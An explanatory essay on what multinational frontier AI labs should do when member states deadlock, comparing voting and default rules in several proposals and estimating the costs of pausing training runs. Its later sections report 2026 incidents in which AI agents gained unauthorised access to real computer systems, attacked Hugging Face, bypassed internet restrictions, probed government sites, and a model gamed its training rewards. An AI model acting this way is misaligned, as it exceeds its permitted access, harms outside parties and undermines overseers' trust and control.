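# Freeze, continue or dissolve: what should happen when the members of a joint AI lab cannot agree

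## What is a default outcome, and why does every joint lab have one?

A joint AI lab is a frontier AI developer that several states own and oversee together. A frontier developer's models are at or near the limit of what AI systems can do. The member states would share the costs and results, and would have to decide together what the lab may build. Sometimes they will fail to decide. The default outcome is what happens then, whether the rules prescribe it or it results from the practical situation.

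Plans for such labs go back several years. They are often called "CERN for AI", after the European particle physics laboratory. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes a version that would train frontier models for broadly shared benefit. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) describes a lab whose members are "bridge powers", mid-sized states that would pool the most expensive stage of training. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), by the research group Forethought, outlines a project with nine founding states, led by the United States.

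The closest thing to a real case is the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), which Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched with the European Commission in December 2026. According to the French presidency's announcement, Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026), it will start with more than €1 billion. The participating states also plan to add 100 million hours a year on graphics processors, the chips that do most AI training, which is equivalent to about 11,400 chips running day and night. It is doubtful that EFAI is a frontier developer for now, since its founders want to look beyond large language models and pursue long-term research. But its ownership fits that of a joint lab, because a consortium of states will be its shareholder, as the news site Libnanews reports in *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI*.

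The members of a joint lab have to keep making decisions about work already under way, whereas states in a treaty that only restricts AI agree on what nobody may do. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty of this second kind, in which a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of training and ban dangerous research.

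### What the members decide

Most of their decisions concern a training run, the long computation in which a model learns from data. The run adjusts the model's weights, the large set of numbers that determines how it responds to an input. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can use the model. Developers usually start with pre-training, which teaches the model to predict text and other data. They later add reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training software strengthens whatever led to success. The software periodically saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model and its training state from which training can resume.

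Members first decide whether to start a training run and, once it is under way, whether to continue it. They may then let the lab's own staff use the model, for instance to write code or help build its successor. Deployment comes next, when the lab gives outside users access, normally through a service it can switch off. The last step is to release the weights, so others can download the model and run it on their own machines.

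Published designs already leave some of these steps to a vote or a board. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025), written for a single American project, would give a board of technical experts binding authority over training new models and expanding a system's permissions. Forethought's plan would require a two-thirds majority for major decisions, including deployment and the release of weights.

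Some of these steps are much easier to reverse than others. The lab can shut down a service, but it cannot recall weights that outsiders have copied. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) argues that people control an irreversible decision only if they can prevent it.

### When is a lab in deadlock?

Suppose a joint lab has nine equal members, and any decision needs six votes. A training run is half done when a test of the latest checkpoint worries some members. Five want to proceed and four want to stop, so motions to do either fail. If neither motion has reached six votes by the deadline, the lab is in deadlock.

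Deadlock differs from the rejection of a proposal because the motion to proceed and the motion to stop must both fail. If only two members had wanted to proceed, their motion would still have failed, but the motion to stop would have passed with seven votes and the lab would have had a decision. People confuse the two because many bodies vote on a single motion and treat its failure as the answer. A joint lab that did the same would be adopting a default without saying so. If "not approved" means "stopped", the members have chosen to halt whatever they cannot agree on, and if they can only propose motions to stop, they have chosen to let it continue.

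A meeting lacks a quorum when too few members attend for any vote to count, and the chair can fix that by calling another meeting. Most international organisations set the quorum at a simple majority of the membership, according to a 1980 study by Zamora summarised in Forethought's self-described rough note, *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026). For the invented lab's nine members, that quorum would be five, but the lab needs six to decide anything, so a valid meeting could be unable to pass a motion. If the absent members stay away until the deadline, the lab still ends up in deadlock.

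Withdrawal changes who is voting. If one of the four opponents leaves, the other side has five votes out of eight, still short of six. If two leave, and the rule is two-thirds of the membership instead of a fixed six, five votes out of seven are enough and the run proceeds. A departing state may also take money or machines with it. But a member decides to withdraw on its own, while deadlock can happen even when all nine members want to keep the lab.

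The more votes a decision needs, the more ways members can deadlock. Let *n* be the number of members, *q* the votes needed (more than half), and *p* the number who want to proceed, with everyone else wanting to stop. Deadlock occurs when *p* and *n* − *p* are both smaller than *q*, which is true of 2*q* − *n* − 1 possible splits, so each extra vote required adds two. With nine members and a five-vote threshold, no split causes deadlock unless somebody abstains. At six votes, two of the ten possible splits do, five to four and four to five. At seven votes four do, and under unanimity eight do, every split except the two in which all nine agree. The splits are not equally likely, so these counts don't predict how often a real lab would deadlock.

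The literature has paid more attention to the voting threshold than to what happens when members fail to reach it. *International AI Institutions*, a review of 49 proposals for new AI bodies, lists the choice between consensus and simple majority among the open design questions. Posner and Sykes, whose work Forethought's overview also summarises, describe a trade-off in which a higher threshold makes decisions slower and harder to reach but protects states from being outvoted. States that fear being outvoted on something as consequential as frontier AI will presumably ask for a high threshold, which will make deadlocks more frequent.

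### Three defaults, one vote

Under a freeze, the disputed training or deployment stops, with the model saved, until the members decide. Under continuation, the disputed work goes on until the members decide to stop it. Under dissolution, the members wind up the lab and divide its assets, delete them or place them in trust.

Now apply each rule to the same five-to-four vote. A freeze halts the run, and the four have what they wanted. Under continuation the run carries on, and the five have what they wanted. Dissolution ends the lab, which may be what none of the nine wanted. Not one vote has changed. (Members who know the rule might well vote differently, but the example holds their votes fixed.)

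| Want to proceed | Want to stop | Freeze | Continuation | Dissolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 to 9 | 0 to 3 | Run proceeds | Run proceeds | Run proceeds |
| 5 | 4 | Run halts | Run proceeds | Lab ends |
| 4 | 5 | Run halts | Run proceeds | Lab ends |
| 0 to 3 | 6 to 9 | Run halts | Run halts | Run halts |

The default decides the outcome only in the two middle rows. In the third row, a majority wants to stop, but the run proceeds if the default is continuation.

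The blocking minority, the smallest group of members able to prevent a decision, is *n* − *q* + 1, which makes four in this lab. The default doesn't change that number, because it doesn't change the voting rule, but it does change what four members can achieve by blocking. Under a freeze, four opponents can keep the run halted for as long as they like, while four supporters who defeat a motion to stop gain nothing, since the run halts anyway. Under continuation, four supporters can keep the run going against five objectors, and four opponents gain nothing by blocking a motion to continue. Under dissolution, four members who vote against both motions end the lab, however the other five vote.

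The phrase "six votes for any decision" is a little misleading, because the number of votes needed to proceed or halt depends on the default. If the default is a freeze, it takes six votes to proceed and only four to halt. If the default is continuation, those numbers are reversed. A state that negotiates hard over the threshold but leaves the default to the lawyers is therefore letting them decide half of the voting rule.

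### What if the treaty has no clause on deadlock?

Founders might leave out all three defaults, perhaps because they cannot agree on one or find it awkward to plan for failure at a signing ceremony. A training run will still either continue or stop. If it is already under way, it keeps running on its cluster of machines until it finishes, breaks down or someone halts it, so the lab gets continuation unless someone intervenes. A run that nobody has started stays unstarted, which looks like a freeze.

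Somebody can always intervene in a deadlock, and without a rule the decision falls to whoever is able to act. The lab's director may order a halt or decline to. The state where the data centre stands may cut the power, or send in officials to keep the machines running. Rosenbacke and colleagues distinguish technical control, which is whether anyone can stop a system, from institutional control, which is whether identifiable people have the authority, information, independence and time to decide that it should stop. A treaty without a deadlock clause doesn't change who has technical control, but it gives nobody the authority to use it, so those who have it act on their own judgement or their government's.

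The people who operate a joint project's systems need not be the people who vote on its decisions. Intelsat was the international organisation that built and owned the global satellite communications network. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* recounts that member states voted in proportion to their use of the system, while COMSAT, a private company that the US government had set up, managed it for the first 15 years. EFAI may develop a similar split between voting and operation. Libnanews reports that the lab will choose projects and allocate computing time, but that the time will come from public machines in the participating states. The launch document does not settle which sites will supply it or how much each state will give. If those states disagree about a run, the host of the machines could presumably withdraw its computing time, even if the others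 object.

Forethought's plan would spread the data centres over several countries and give the leadership of every founding member access to kill switches, in case the United States seizes the machines. The switches also affect the default outcome, because if each of the nine founders can use its switch alone, any one of them can cause a freeze, whatever threshold the treaty sets.

If members wait to choose a default until they need one, they will already know whom each default favours. In the invented lab, the five would vote for continuation and the four for a freeze. Since any decision needs six votes, the motion on the default would fail just as the motions on the run did. Rosenbacke and colleagues make a related point about stock exchanges, which halt trading at a price level fixed in advance so that nobody has to make the choice in a panic. The founding of a lab is probably the only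 time when agreeing on a default is relatively easy, because no state yet knows which side of a future dispute it will be on.

### Why does it matter whether the run has started?

Before a run begins, a freeze barely disrupts the lab, because there is no model to save or job to interrupt and the chips can do other work. The meaning of "continue" is less clear at that stage, because no run is under way. The founders would have to specify whether the lab may start a planned run unless six members object, or may only carry on with work the members have already approved. The first reading gives management far more power.

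Rosenbacke and colleagues mention the roll call before a rocket launch, in which each station answers in turn and a single "no-go" holds the rocket on the pad. Holding the rocket is easy before launch but impossible a minute after lift-off. A training run under way falls between these cases. Engineers can save a checkpoint and stop, but members have already paid for the computing time, a cluster is standing ready, and a partly trained model exists that some state might want to copy or keep. Members can also learn more by testing the checkpoint, and such a test may have started the dispute.

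Timing also matters more when members argue over a run in progress than over one that has not started, because the run may finish before they decide. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the run has 30 days left and the rules allow 45 days to reach a decision. If training continues during the debate, it will finish 15 days before the lab can be in deadlock, and a default of freeze could then halt only the use of the finished model. Founders who want a freeze to protect anyone therefore need a second rule for the days between the first objection and the deadline.

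## What do existing proposals say happens when members disagree?

None of the more detailed plans for a joint lab sets a general default for what happens when members deadlock. They do specify what the lab would need before it could act, whether votes, proof of safety or one government's consent, and the default follows from that requirement. The default can differ between training and deployment within the same plan.

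Four proposals are detailed enough to compare. Forethought's comes with a draft treaty under which a simple majority would settle all but the major decisions. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, propose a single lab with a worldwide monopoly on advanced AI, which would stop building whenever it could not prove its models safe. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI that can do essentially all the economically useful work people can.) Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes a partnership of the United States, its allies and private companies, and thinks the partners are unlikely to vote at all. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) drafted a treaty that would restrict AI and create no lab, but it has a council that could deadlock, and it explicitly provides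 that a change fails without consensus.

| If members disagree about | Forethought | Hausenloy and colleagues | Belfield | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting a training run | US majority decides | No run until current models are proven safe | US decides | No run if the US or China objects |
| Pausing a run under way | US majority decides | Run stops if safety is unproven | US decides | Run continues if the US or China vetoes the pause |
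| Deploying a model | Freeze without two-thirds | Freeze until verified safe | US decides | No lab, so no deployment vote |
| Changing the rules | Old rules stand | Not stated | US decides | Old rules stand, but emergency limits lapse |

### Who can stop a training run?

Forethought's draft treaty does not include starting, pausing or ending a training run among its nine kinds of major decision. These are therefore ordinary decisions, which need a majority of the votes. Votes are allocated by equity. The United States would hold 52% of the equity, and the other eight founders would hold 15% between them.

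Under these rules, a deadlock over training can't occur unless the United States abstains. Otherwise, the United States decides whether a run continues or stops, even if every other member disagrees. Forethought accepts this deliberately because it thinks American control makes the project more feasible and its decisions faster. The treaty itself favours neither continuing nor stopping. In practice training would probably tend to continue, since the United States would have put the most money into it, but that is a guess about American preferences.

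Forethought wants the project to be far enough ahead of its rivals that it can slow down, or pause for a few months at a time, once AI begins to accelerate AI research. But the other members could not bring about such a pause by voting for it.

Members of a joint lab might set an authorised envelope, meaning limits on compute, tools and use that they approve before any dispute, through a responsible scaling policy. Under such a policy, a developer commits in advance to the safeguards it will need at each level of capability, and to stopping if it lacks them. Forethought's draft requires AI development to follow a responsible scaling policy "to be agreed upon by a supermajority of voting share", but it contains no rule for the period before members agree, or for the case where they never do. The draft could mean that no training may begin without a policy, which would make the default a freeze.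 It could also mean that the lab may train by ordinary majority until a policy exists, in which case a deadlock over the policy would leave the United States free to go ahead. Founders who care about the policy would need to specify which they mean.

The other members have some control at the beginning. The project would hire one or more companies to develop its models, and choosing them is a major decision, so a deadlock over the contract would stop the lab before it trained anything.

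Belfield allocates power in much the same way, but without any votes. He expects the US government to consult its partners and then decide. Because the partners could leave, the project would have to act in ways that most of them could more or less accept. He also considers whether the allies could threaten to build a rival lab, using Dutch and East Asian chip suppliers, British and Canadian researchers, and cheap energy from Canada, France and Scandinavia. He thinks the threat would give them some leverage but calls the rival lab very much a second-best option, not least because the East Asian allies depend on the United States for their defence. During a dispute, then, the run continues if the US government wants it to, and each unhappy partner decides whether to stay.

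A lab without a dominant member could continue through a disagreement by delegating decisions to its leadership. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* calls for rapid decisions and warns against the lengthy consensus processes that have slowed earlier international projects. It recommends that member states oversee the lab while an appointed leadership runs its operations autonomously, and it leaves the details to the founders. If a training run counts as an operational matter, the leadership could presumably carry on while the states argued. But the states would be arguing about exactly that, and the blueprint gives no test for what counts as operational.

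### Proof instead of votes

Hausenloy and colleagues put the burden of proof on whoever wants to build. Their proposed lab would start with models about as capable as the largest of 2023 and try to make them provably safe. It would slowly move on to more capable models if it succeeded, and otherwise stop and wait for new evidence or a breakthrough. The default is a freeze, stricter than a voting rule could produce, because the lab is supposed to wait for proof even if every member wants to proceed.

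However, somebody has to decide whether the proof is good enough, and Hausenloy and colleagues name neither a body to do it nor a voting rule. If every member state must accept the proof, the principle works almost like a unanimity rule. A single sceptical state could then freeze the lab indefinitely, and it would rarely lack grounds to object, because researchers have no agreed standard for proving a large model safe. If the lab's director decides instead, the principle works almost like delegation, and disagreement among the states doesn't affect the run.

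*A Joint International AI Lab* (Cass-Beggs, da Mota and Reddy, 2025) also takes a containment institution as its precedent for operating protocols and decision-making: the Biosafety Level 4 laboratory, which handles the most dangerous pathogens. A joint lab on this model would presumably need clearance before a risky experiment and stay idle without it. Biosafety practice is less helpful on how several governments should share the power to give clearance, because such a laboratory normally answers to one government.

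The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues divides power over training runs between two governments. It bans runs above 10²⁴ FLOP (floating-point operations, the elementary calculations a computer performs). For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve in writing before the run starts. The lower figure is about a week's work for 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips. If either inspector refuses, the run does not start. This default changes once a run has begun.

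Once training has started, the treaty's technical body can order a pause if monitoring reveals worrying capabilities or behaviour. But each member of the council, initially the United States and China, can veto the technical body's decisions, and the article makes no exception for pauses. Read literally, it would let China block an American run before it began, but once the run had started, the United States could keep it going by vetoing any pause. Scher and colleagues want to prevent dangerous training, so they may well not have intended this. A joint lab that copied the article would need to exempt pause orders from the veto.

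### How many votes does deployment take?

Under Forethought's two-thirds rule for major decisions, a model that falls short of the required votes stays in the lab.

How hard it is to reach two-thirds depends on which equity carries votes, and the draft is unclear about this. Besides the founders' 67%, it reserves 10% for countries in good standing, meaning those that have not attacked members or trained large models without permission. The remaining 23% is for sale in stages to later members. Companies may buy some of it, but only countries get votes.

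If all the equity counts, the United States and the eight other founders together hold 67%, a third of a percentage point more than the 66.7% they need to deploy a model. Any founder with a stake larger than that margin could prevent deployment, unless a country outside the founding group voted with the others. The eight would hold nearly 2% each on average. If the 23% carries no votes, the United States alone holds 52 of 77 points, or 67.5%, and could deploy a model over the objections of everyone else.

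| Equity that carries votes | US share of votes | Further points the US needs for two-thirds |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 points | 52.0% | 14.7 |
| All except the reserved 10 | 57.8% | 8 |
| All except the 23 for sale | 67.5% | None |
| The founders' 67 only | 77.6% | None |

The United States' 52 points meet the two-thirds requirement as long as no more than 78 points count in the vote. If the reserved 10% counts, the United States loses the power to deploy alone once other countries own more than one of the 23 points for sale, and if it doesn't, once they own more than 11. The two-thirds rule might therefore not constrain the United States at all in the project's first years, before many countries had bought in. Later it would need support, but with enough from the new buyers it could outvote all eight other founders.

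The main text of Forethought's plan prevents this by also requiring the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members, or six of nine. The United States would need five others to agree, and any four founders could keep a model undeployed, however little equity they held. The draft treaty in the appendix omits this condition. This looks like an oversight in a note that Forethought describes as work in progress and expects to be wrong in many specifics. But if governments used the treaty text, the default on deployment could be whatever the United States preferred, rather than the freeze the main text provides.

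A two-thirds rule doesn't always favour caution, either. Suppose a model is already in public use and some members want to withdraw it. The main text counts "deployment decisions" as major, and these seem to include withdrawal, so the service would stay up unless two-thirds voted to withdraw it. The draft treaty covers only when to deploy a model, so withdrawal might be an ordinary decision that the United States could make alone.

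Other items on the list work the same way. Refusing a willing applicant takes a two-thirds majority, so members who can't agree about a new state must let it in. Enforcing the lab's agreements also takes two-thirds, so if members deadlock over an alleged breach, the accused member can carry on.

### Switches and keys

Besides the kill switches, Forethought proposes another safeguard that doesn't depend on the lab's votes. The lab would encrypt the weights, if that proves technically feasible, and divide them among the founders. Nobody could decrypt them unless two-thirds of the founders agreed.

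Dividing the weights among the founders is, like the switches, a precaution against the United States, but it would also affect ordinary disputes. A deployment that won enough equity votes could still fail because four founders withheld their parts of the weights. If the lab protected its checkpoints in the same way, one founder with a switch might be able to halt a run that six would then have to agree to resume. These safeguards would strongly favour a freeze, even though the plan's voting rules let the United States keep a run going.

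The founder with the switch might not have a seat on the board, because Forethought would limit seats to countries with more than 1% of the investment. The eight share only 15%, so the smaller founders could fall below that threshold. The draft treaty contains neither safeguard, so votes would decide a deadlock under the treaty, whereas under the main text a single founder may be able to stop the machines.

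### What happens to an emergency limit?

Votes can take weeks to arrange, so the two treaty drafts associated with MIRI let an official act first. The draft with the larger council appears on the website If Anyone Builds It, which accompanies a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. That council's 15 seats go to the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states, with one vote each. The members try to reach consensus for 24 hours and then vote. A proposed change passes if a majority of those present and voting accept it, and a tie counts as a rejection. Passing takes eight votes if all 15 members vote, but six if only the quorum of ten does.

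Since the treaty exists to restrict AI, rejecting a change normally leaves the restrictions in place, and a deadlock amounts to a freeze. But if waiting would be a security risk, the Director-General, who heads the technical staff, can immediately change the limit on training, the size of chip cluster that needs monitoring, or the boundaries of forbidden research. The change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it.

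If researchers found a way to get dangerous capabilities from much smaller training runs, the Director-General could lower the limit. If the council then split seven to seven with one abstention, the old limit would return after 30 days, and the larger runs would become legal again although no majority had found them safe. Members who dislike an emergency limit can therefore end it by preventing its approval, even if they don't have the votes to repeal it.

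The version by Scher and colleagues has the same 30-day period but requires consensus to extend an emergency limit beyond it. The United States or China could therefore end the limit alone, whereas in the larger council enough members would have to withhold support to deny it a majority. In a joint lab, a clause of this kind would freeze work for the first month of a dispute and then let it continue.

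A reasonable argument for the lapse is that without it, one official could turn a temporary order into permanent policy whenever the members were divided. But the lapse rewards delay, and 30 days may not be enough to find out what a new model can do. It also assumes that the older limit is safer, which is doubtful when the emergency arose because that limit had become too loose.

Intelsat, the satellite organisation on which Forethought bases its plan, dealt with delay differently, by lowering the vote needed for some decisions. Under its interim agreements of 1964, fourteen kinds of important decision needed the votes of the United States plus another 12.5% of the total. For some of these, including budgets, contracts and launches, the additional share fell to 8.5% if the members had not agreed after 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly 8.5%, so the Europeans could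 delay a launch for two months but not block it permanently. The United States still needed some allied support.

This rule makes a decision easier to reach as time passes, but it doesn't specify what happens if the members still can't reach one. Its effect is hard to judge because the members took most decisions unanimously. Forethought's draft for AI has no similar rule.

### What if the agreement itself runs out?

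Forethought's draft treaty is an interim arrangement. The members are to replace it with a definitive one within five years of developing AGI, or in 2045 if that comes sooner. If they dispute whether AGI has arrived, an expert committee would decide. The draft sets no outcome if they fail to agree on a replacement.

If the interim rules continued, the United States would keep its 52% for as long as the talks failed, and might not hurry to finish them. If the rules expired, failed talks would dissolve the lab, possibly just after it had built the most capable AI system in the world. The draft doesn't favor either reading. This is probably its most serious gap, since it affects the whole lab and would matter when control of the lab was most valuable.

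Intelsat made the same transition, but slowly. Talks on the definitive agreements opened in February 1969, the members settled the text in May 1971, and the agreements took effect in February 1973. The interim agreements stayed in force until then. The United States gave up a good deal of its voting power, as it had expected to. Its share of the votes started at 60.1% and could not fall below 50.5% under the interim rules, but the new agreements capped it at 40%. Forethought treats this as a precedent for AI, but a state that had just helped develop AGI would be giving up far more than influence over a telephone and television network.

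The founders of EFAI, the European lab, still have time to settle such questions, since it is expected to start in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*. The states are still setting up the consortium through which they will share computing power and the legal entity that will run the lab, according to Super Express' *Powstanie europejskie laboratorium AI. Polska dołącza do technologicznej szarży*. The founding documents of those two bodies would normally contain the voting and exit rules, but none appear to be public yet.

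The lab's known structure suggests that work would continue. Libnanews reports that the lab, a non-profit company, will hire its own researchers and choose its projects. An advisory committee of researchers and entrepreneurs, serving in a personal capacity, will help choose the management and write the rules for allocating public computing time. If the management keeps control of projects, a dispute between two governments would not by itself halt a training run.

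But the private partners' pledge of €800 million in money, computing time and engineering help covers only five years, as would the computing time that the states are considering. A government or company that didn't want to continue could wait for its commitment to expire. If too few renewed, the lab would lose the means to train large models, even if its statutes made continuation the default.

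## What does a freeze stop, and what does it cost to pause a training run?

Several of these plans would stop part of a lab's work during a disagreement, and the losses depend on which part. The narrowest freeze halts one training run. A wider one might also halt the lab's other runs, its staff's use of the models, its tests, its services to outsiders and even its safety research.

| What the freeze covers | Main benefit | Main drawback |
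|---|---|---|
| The disputed run | That model gains no new abilities | Staff can still use the latest checkpoint |
| All training of advanced models | No similar run can replace the disputed one | Undisputed projects also wait |
| Internal use | The model can't affect the lab's own code and machines | Staff lose a tool they work with |
| Evaluation | No accidents during tests | Members learn nothing new about the model |
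| Deployed services | The public is safe from a model already in use | Customers lose a service they may rely on |
| Safety research | No accidents during experiments | The work that might settle the dispute also stops |

A narrow freeze costs less because the lab can give the chips and staff other work. But if it covers only the disputed run, staff can keep using the checkpoint to write software or produce training data for another model. Managers could also start a second run with nearly the same settings. In the invented lab of nine members, the four who wanted to stop would then have halted one run, but the work that worried them would continue.

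Founders may want to exempt evaluation and safety research from the freeze, since new evidence could change a member's vote. The exemption carries some risk. In July 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, disclosed that Claude had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. It then paused cybersecurity tests by outside testers on unreleased models, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). When the tests resumed, Anthropic asked the testers to run them by default in a sealed environment without internet access. A joint lab could attach the same condition to its exemption.

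A wide freeze can also interrupt safety research. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company paused much of its work that summer while it improved security, and moved safety and alignment projects to the new systems first.

### How do engineers stop a run without losing it?

Engineers let the current training step finish, then save a checkpoint. To resume properly, the run needs both the model's weights and the optimiser state, which is mainly running averages that determine how far each weight moves at the next step. Without these averages, the first updates after a restart could be erratic and undo some of the training. The software must also record its position in the training data, so that the model neither repeats nor skips material. Finally, it must save the random seeds, the numbers it uses to generate choices such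 as the order of examples.

In a common set-up, each parameter takes up 14 bytes in the checkpoint: two for its value, four for a more precise copy, and four for each of two running averages. A model with a trillion parameters therefore has a 14-terabyte checkpoint. At illustrative rates of one terabyte a second and $20 per terabyte a month, the checkpoint takes 14 seconds to save and costs $280 a month to store, so storage cost is no reason to delete a frozen model.

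Reinforcement learning is harder to interrupt. The model may be working on thousands of tasks at once, some of them hours long, each with its own files and running programs. Engineers can let the tasks finish, but the model will keep acting after the members have ordered a stop. They can save the state of every task, which is difficult and may fail if a task depends on something outside the lab. Or they can discard the tasks and lose some computing time. If members are worried about how the model behaves during its tasks, discarding them is probably best. The lab should then discard the whole batch, because keeping only the finished tasks would bias the next update towards short ones.

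The operators also have to reduce power gradually. If each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking (again an illustration), 100,000 chips draw 140 megawatts, and cutting that much demand instantly can disturb the local grid. Training can still stop at once if the operators run filler calculations on the chips and lower the load over several minutes.

Members will want to know that nobody tampers with the saved model. Engineers can give each government a hash of the checkpoint, a short string that changes if anyone alters the file. If the hash still matches months later, that copy is intact, but somebody could still have made a second copy and continued training it elsewhere.

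To restart, engineers load a checkpoint from shortly before the stop, repeat some steps and compare the results with the original log. Small differences are normal, particularly on different chips, because rounding errors accumulate. Large differences suggest a damaged file or changed software, so the lab should keep the exact software version with the checkpoint. The lab should wait until the results pass this check before bringing back the whole cluster and repeating the tests that members care about.

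### How often do runs stop anyway?

Developers are used to restarting large training runs, because hardware failures often interrupt them. Meta recorded 466 interruptions during 54 days of training its Llama 3 models on about 16,000 chips, according to its 2024 technical report. Of these, 419 were unexpected, or about one every three hours. The run still spent more than 90% of its time on useful training, so it lost less than 130 hours, or under 17 minutes per interruption on average, including restarts and repeated work.

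Those figures are old for this field, and the largest clusters have since grown. At the same failure rate per chip, failures would interrupt a run on 100,000 chips about every half hour. Newer hardware may fail more or less often.

How often engineers should save a training run's progress depends partly on how often the run fails. Saving more often takes more time but reduces the work lost at each failure. A standard approximation for the best interval is √(2*CM*), where *C* is the time needed to save and *M* is the average time between failures. With 14 seconds to save and 30 minutes between failures, the best interval is a little under four minutes. A sudden failure would then destroy about two minutes of work on average, besides the time needed to restart. A planned freeze need not destroy any work, since engineers can save immediately before they halt the run.

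The latest checkpoint isn't always the best one to resume from. In February 2026 Anthropic discarded three days of reinforcement learning on its Claude Mythos Preview model, which had started to game its rewards. Engineers went back to a checkpoint from before this behaviour began and changed the training tasks. A joint lab should therefore keep a series of checkpoints during a freeze, so that members can return to an earlier one if they eventually agree that the model went wrong, say, a week before the dispute.

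### What do idle chips cost?

OpenAI used more than 100,000 chips to train GPT-6 Astra in its largest run so far, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), so 100,000 is a realistic size for a frontier cluster. If each chip costs $2 an hour, a stop costs $2 times the number of chips times the hours lost. The table also applies this calculation to the 11,400 chips' worth of computing time that the founders of the European lab EFAI plan to add.

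| Time lost | 100,000 chips | 11,400 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes of work | $50,000 | $5,700 |
| 3 days of work | $14.4 million | $1.6 million |
| 14 idle days | $67.2 million | $7.7 million |
| 30 idle days | $144 million | $16.4 million |

The $2 rate is an illustration, and a lab would need to substitute the price in its own contract. For the larger cluster, each extra dollar an hour adds $72 million to the cost of 30 idle days.

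Almost all the cost of a freeze comes from waiting. Thirty idle days cost as much as 2,880 interruptions of 15 minutes each. A short freeze to run a test is therefore cheap, but one that lasts until governments settle a political dispute could be very expensive.

The lab can reduce this cost by using the chips for other work, such as smaller training runs, tests or services for existing customers. If work of equal value filled 70% of the idle hours, the cost would fall from $144 million to $43 million. But a wide freeze bans much of the work that could fill those hours, so doubling the number of activities it covers can more than double its cost.

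Hardware ageing is a real cost, but the $144 million already includes it. A chip that costs an illustrative $40,000 installed and lasts five years loses about 91 cents of value an hour, whether or not anyone uses it. The $2 hourly rental price has to cover that loss, so adding it to the total would count it twice. Switching the machines off for 30 days would save only about $7 million in electricity, or 5% of the total, at 140 megawatts and an illustrative $70 per megawatt-hour.

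Wages matter less than chips, at least at first. A hypothetical lab with 500 technical staff who each cost $400,000 a year would spend about $17 million a month on wages. The greater danger is that staff leave. They may accept a few weeks of other work but not a year of waiting for governments to agree. A joint lab may also have staff on loan whom their own governments can recall.

When Anthropic put security first in spring 2026, it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, moved some researchers from training to safeguards and security, and paused most new product features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer. Engineers in a deadlocked joint lab could do similar work, but completing it wouldn't end the freeze unless enough members then changed their votes.

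A frozen model also becomes outdated, because its knowledge stops at the date of its training data and other developers find better ways to train. Eventually, starting again costs less than finishing the old run. Suppose better methods halve the cost of reaching a given capability every year, while the cost of finishing the old run stays the same. If the run was a fraction *f* complete when it stopped, starting again becomes cheaper after log₂(1/(1 − *f*)) years. That is less than two months for a run that was 10% complete, a year for one that was half finished, and a little over three years for one that was 90% complete. Members who object early in a run therefore put less at risk in total, but a long freeze is more likely to make resuming pointless. These estimates don't include the effect of falling behind rival labs.

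### What happened when OpenAI and Anthropic paused?

Both companies stopped parts of their work in 2026, for very different lengths of time.

| Developer | What stopped | How long | How work resumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April | Changes to reinforcement-learning tasks | About a month | Staff re-certified the repaired tasks |
| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Two weeks, but longer for the largest run | Project by project, with stricter security |
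| Anthropic, summer | Higher-risk reinforcement-learning tasks | Several weeks | Most training resumed, while some tasks awaited review |
| OpenAI, September | Training, evaluation and tool use for the most capable models | 11 days, by OpenAI's count | After repairs and simulated attacks |

OpenAI's summer pause followed an attack by its agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI first halted any work in its research clusters in which a frontier model could run code or use tools that reached the internet. It soon restored a limited way to run code, then decided project by project what could safely continue. OpenAI has since stressed that the pause did not halt all research, and smaller-scale training and evaluation helped it decide when the largest run could resume. That run restarted on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), while some smaller experimental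 runs remained on hold.

OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays" to its research but gave no total. Experts interviewed for Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) estimated that the computing needed to investigate the attack cost between $4 million and $15 million. That estimate excludes the cost of the delay, which was probably larger.

The new safeguards also keep costing money after work resumes. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring adds about 20% to the computing used to run the models it monitors. If a joint lab monitored work that occupied 30,000 chips all year, the extra 20% would cost about $105 million at $2 per chip-hour. Leaving 100,000 chips idle for two weeks would cost less. Members debating the cost of a freeze should therefore also consider the cost of meeting the conditions for ending it.

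The September pause was wider. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that OpenAI stopped a training run in which an agent had got around its internet restrictions, then paused "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models. (Inference means running a trained model.) Customers may have noticed little, because OpenAI later described the resumed work as training and "internal inference". It also decided never to resume training the model involved.

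NDTV dates the incident to 2 September and Business Standard to 20 September. The later date is more likely, since OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, "11 days" after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. A dropped zero would explain the earlier date. But the 11 days may apply only to the run that OpenAI stopped first. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, dates the decision on the wider pause to around Friday 25 September, so other work may have stopped for less than a week.

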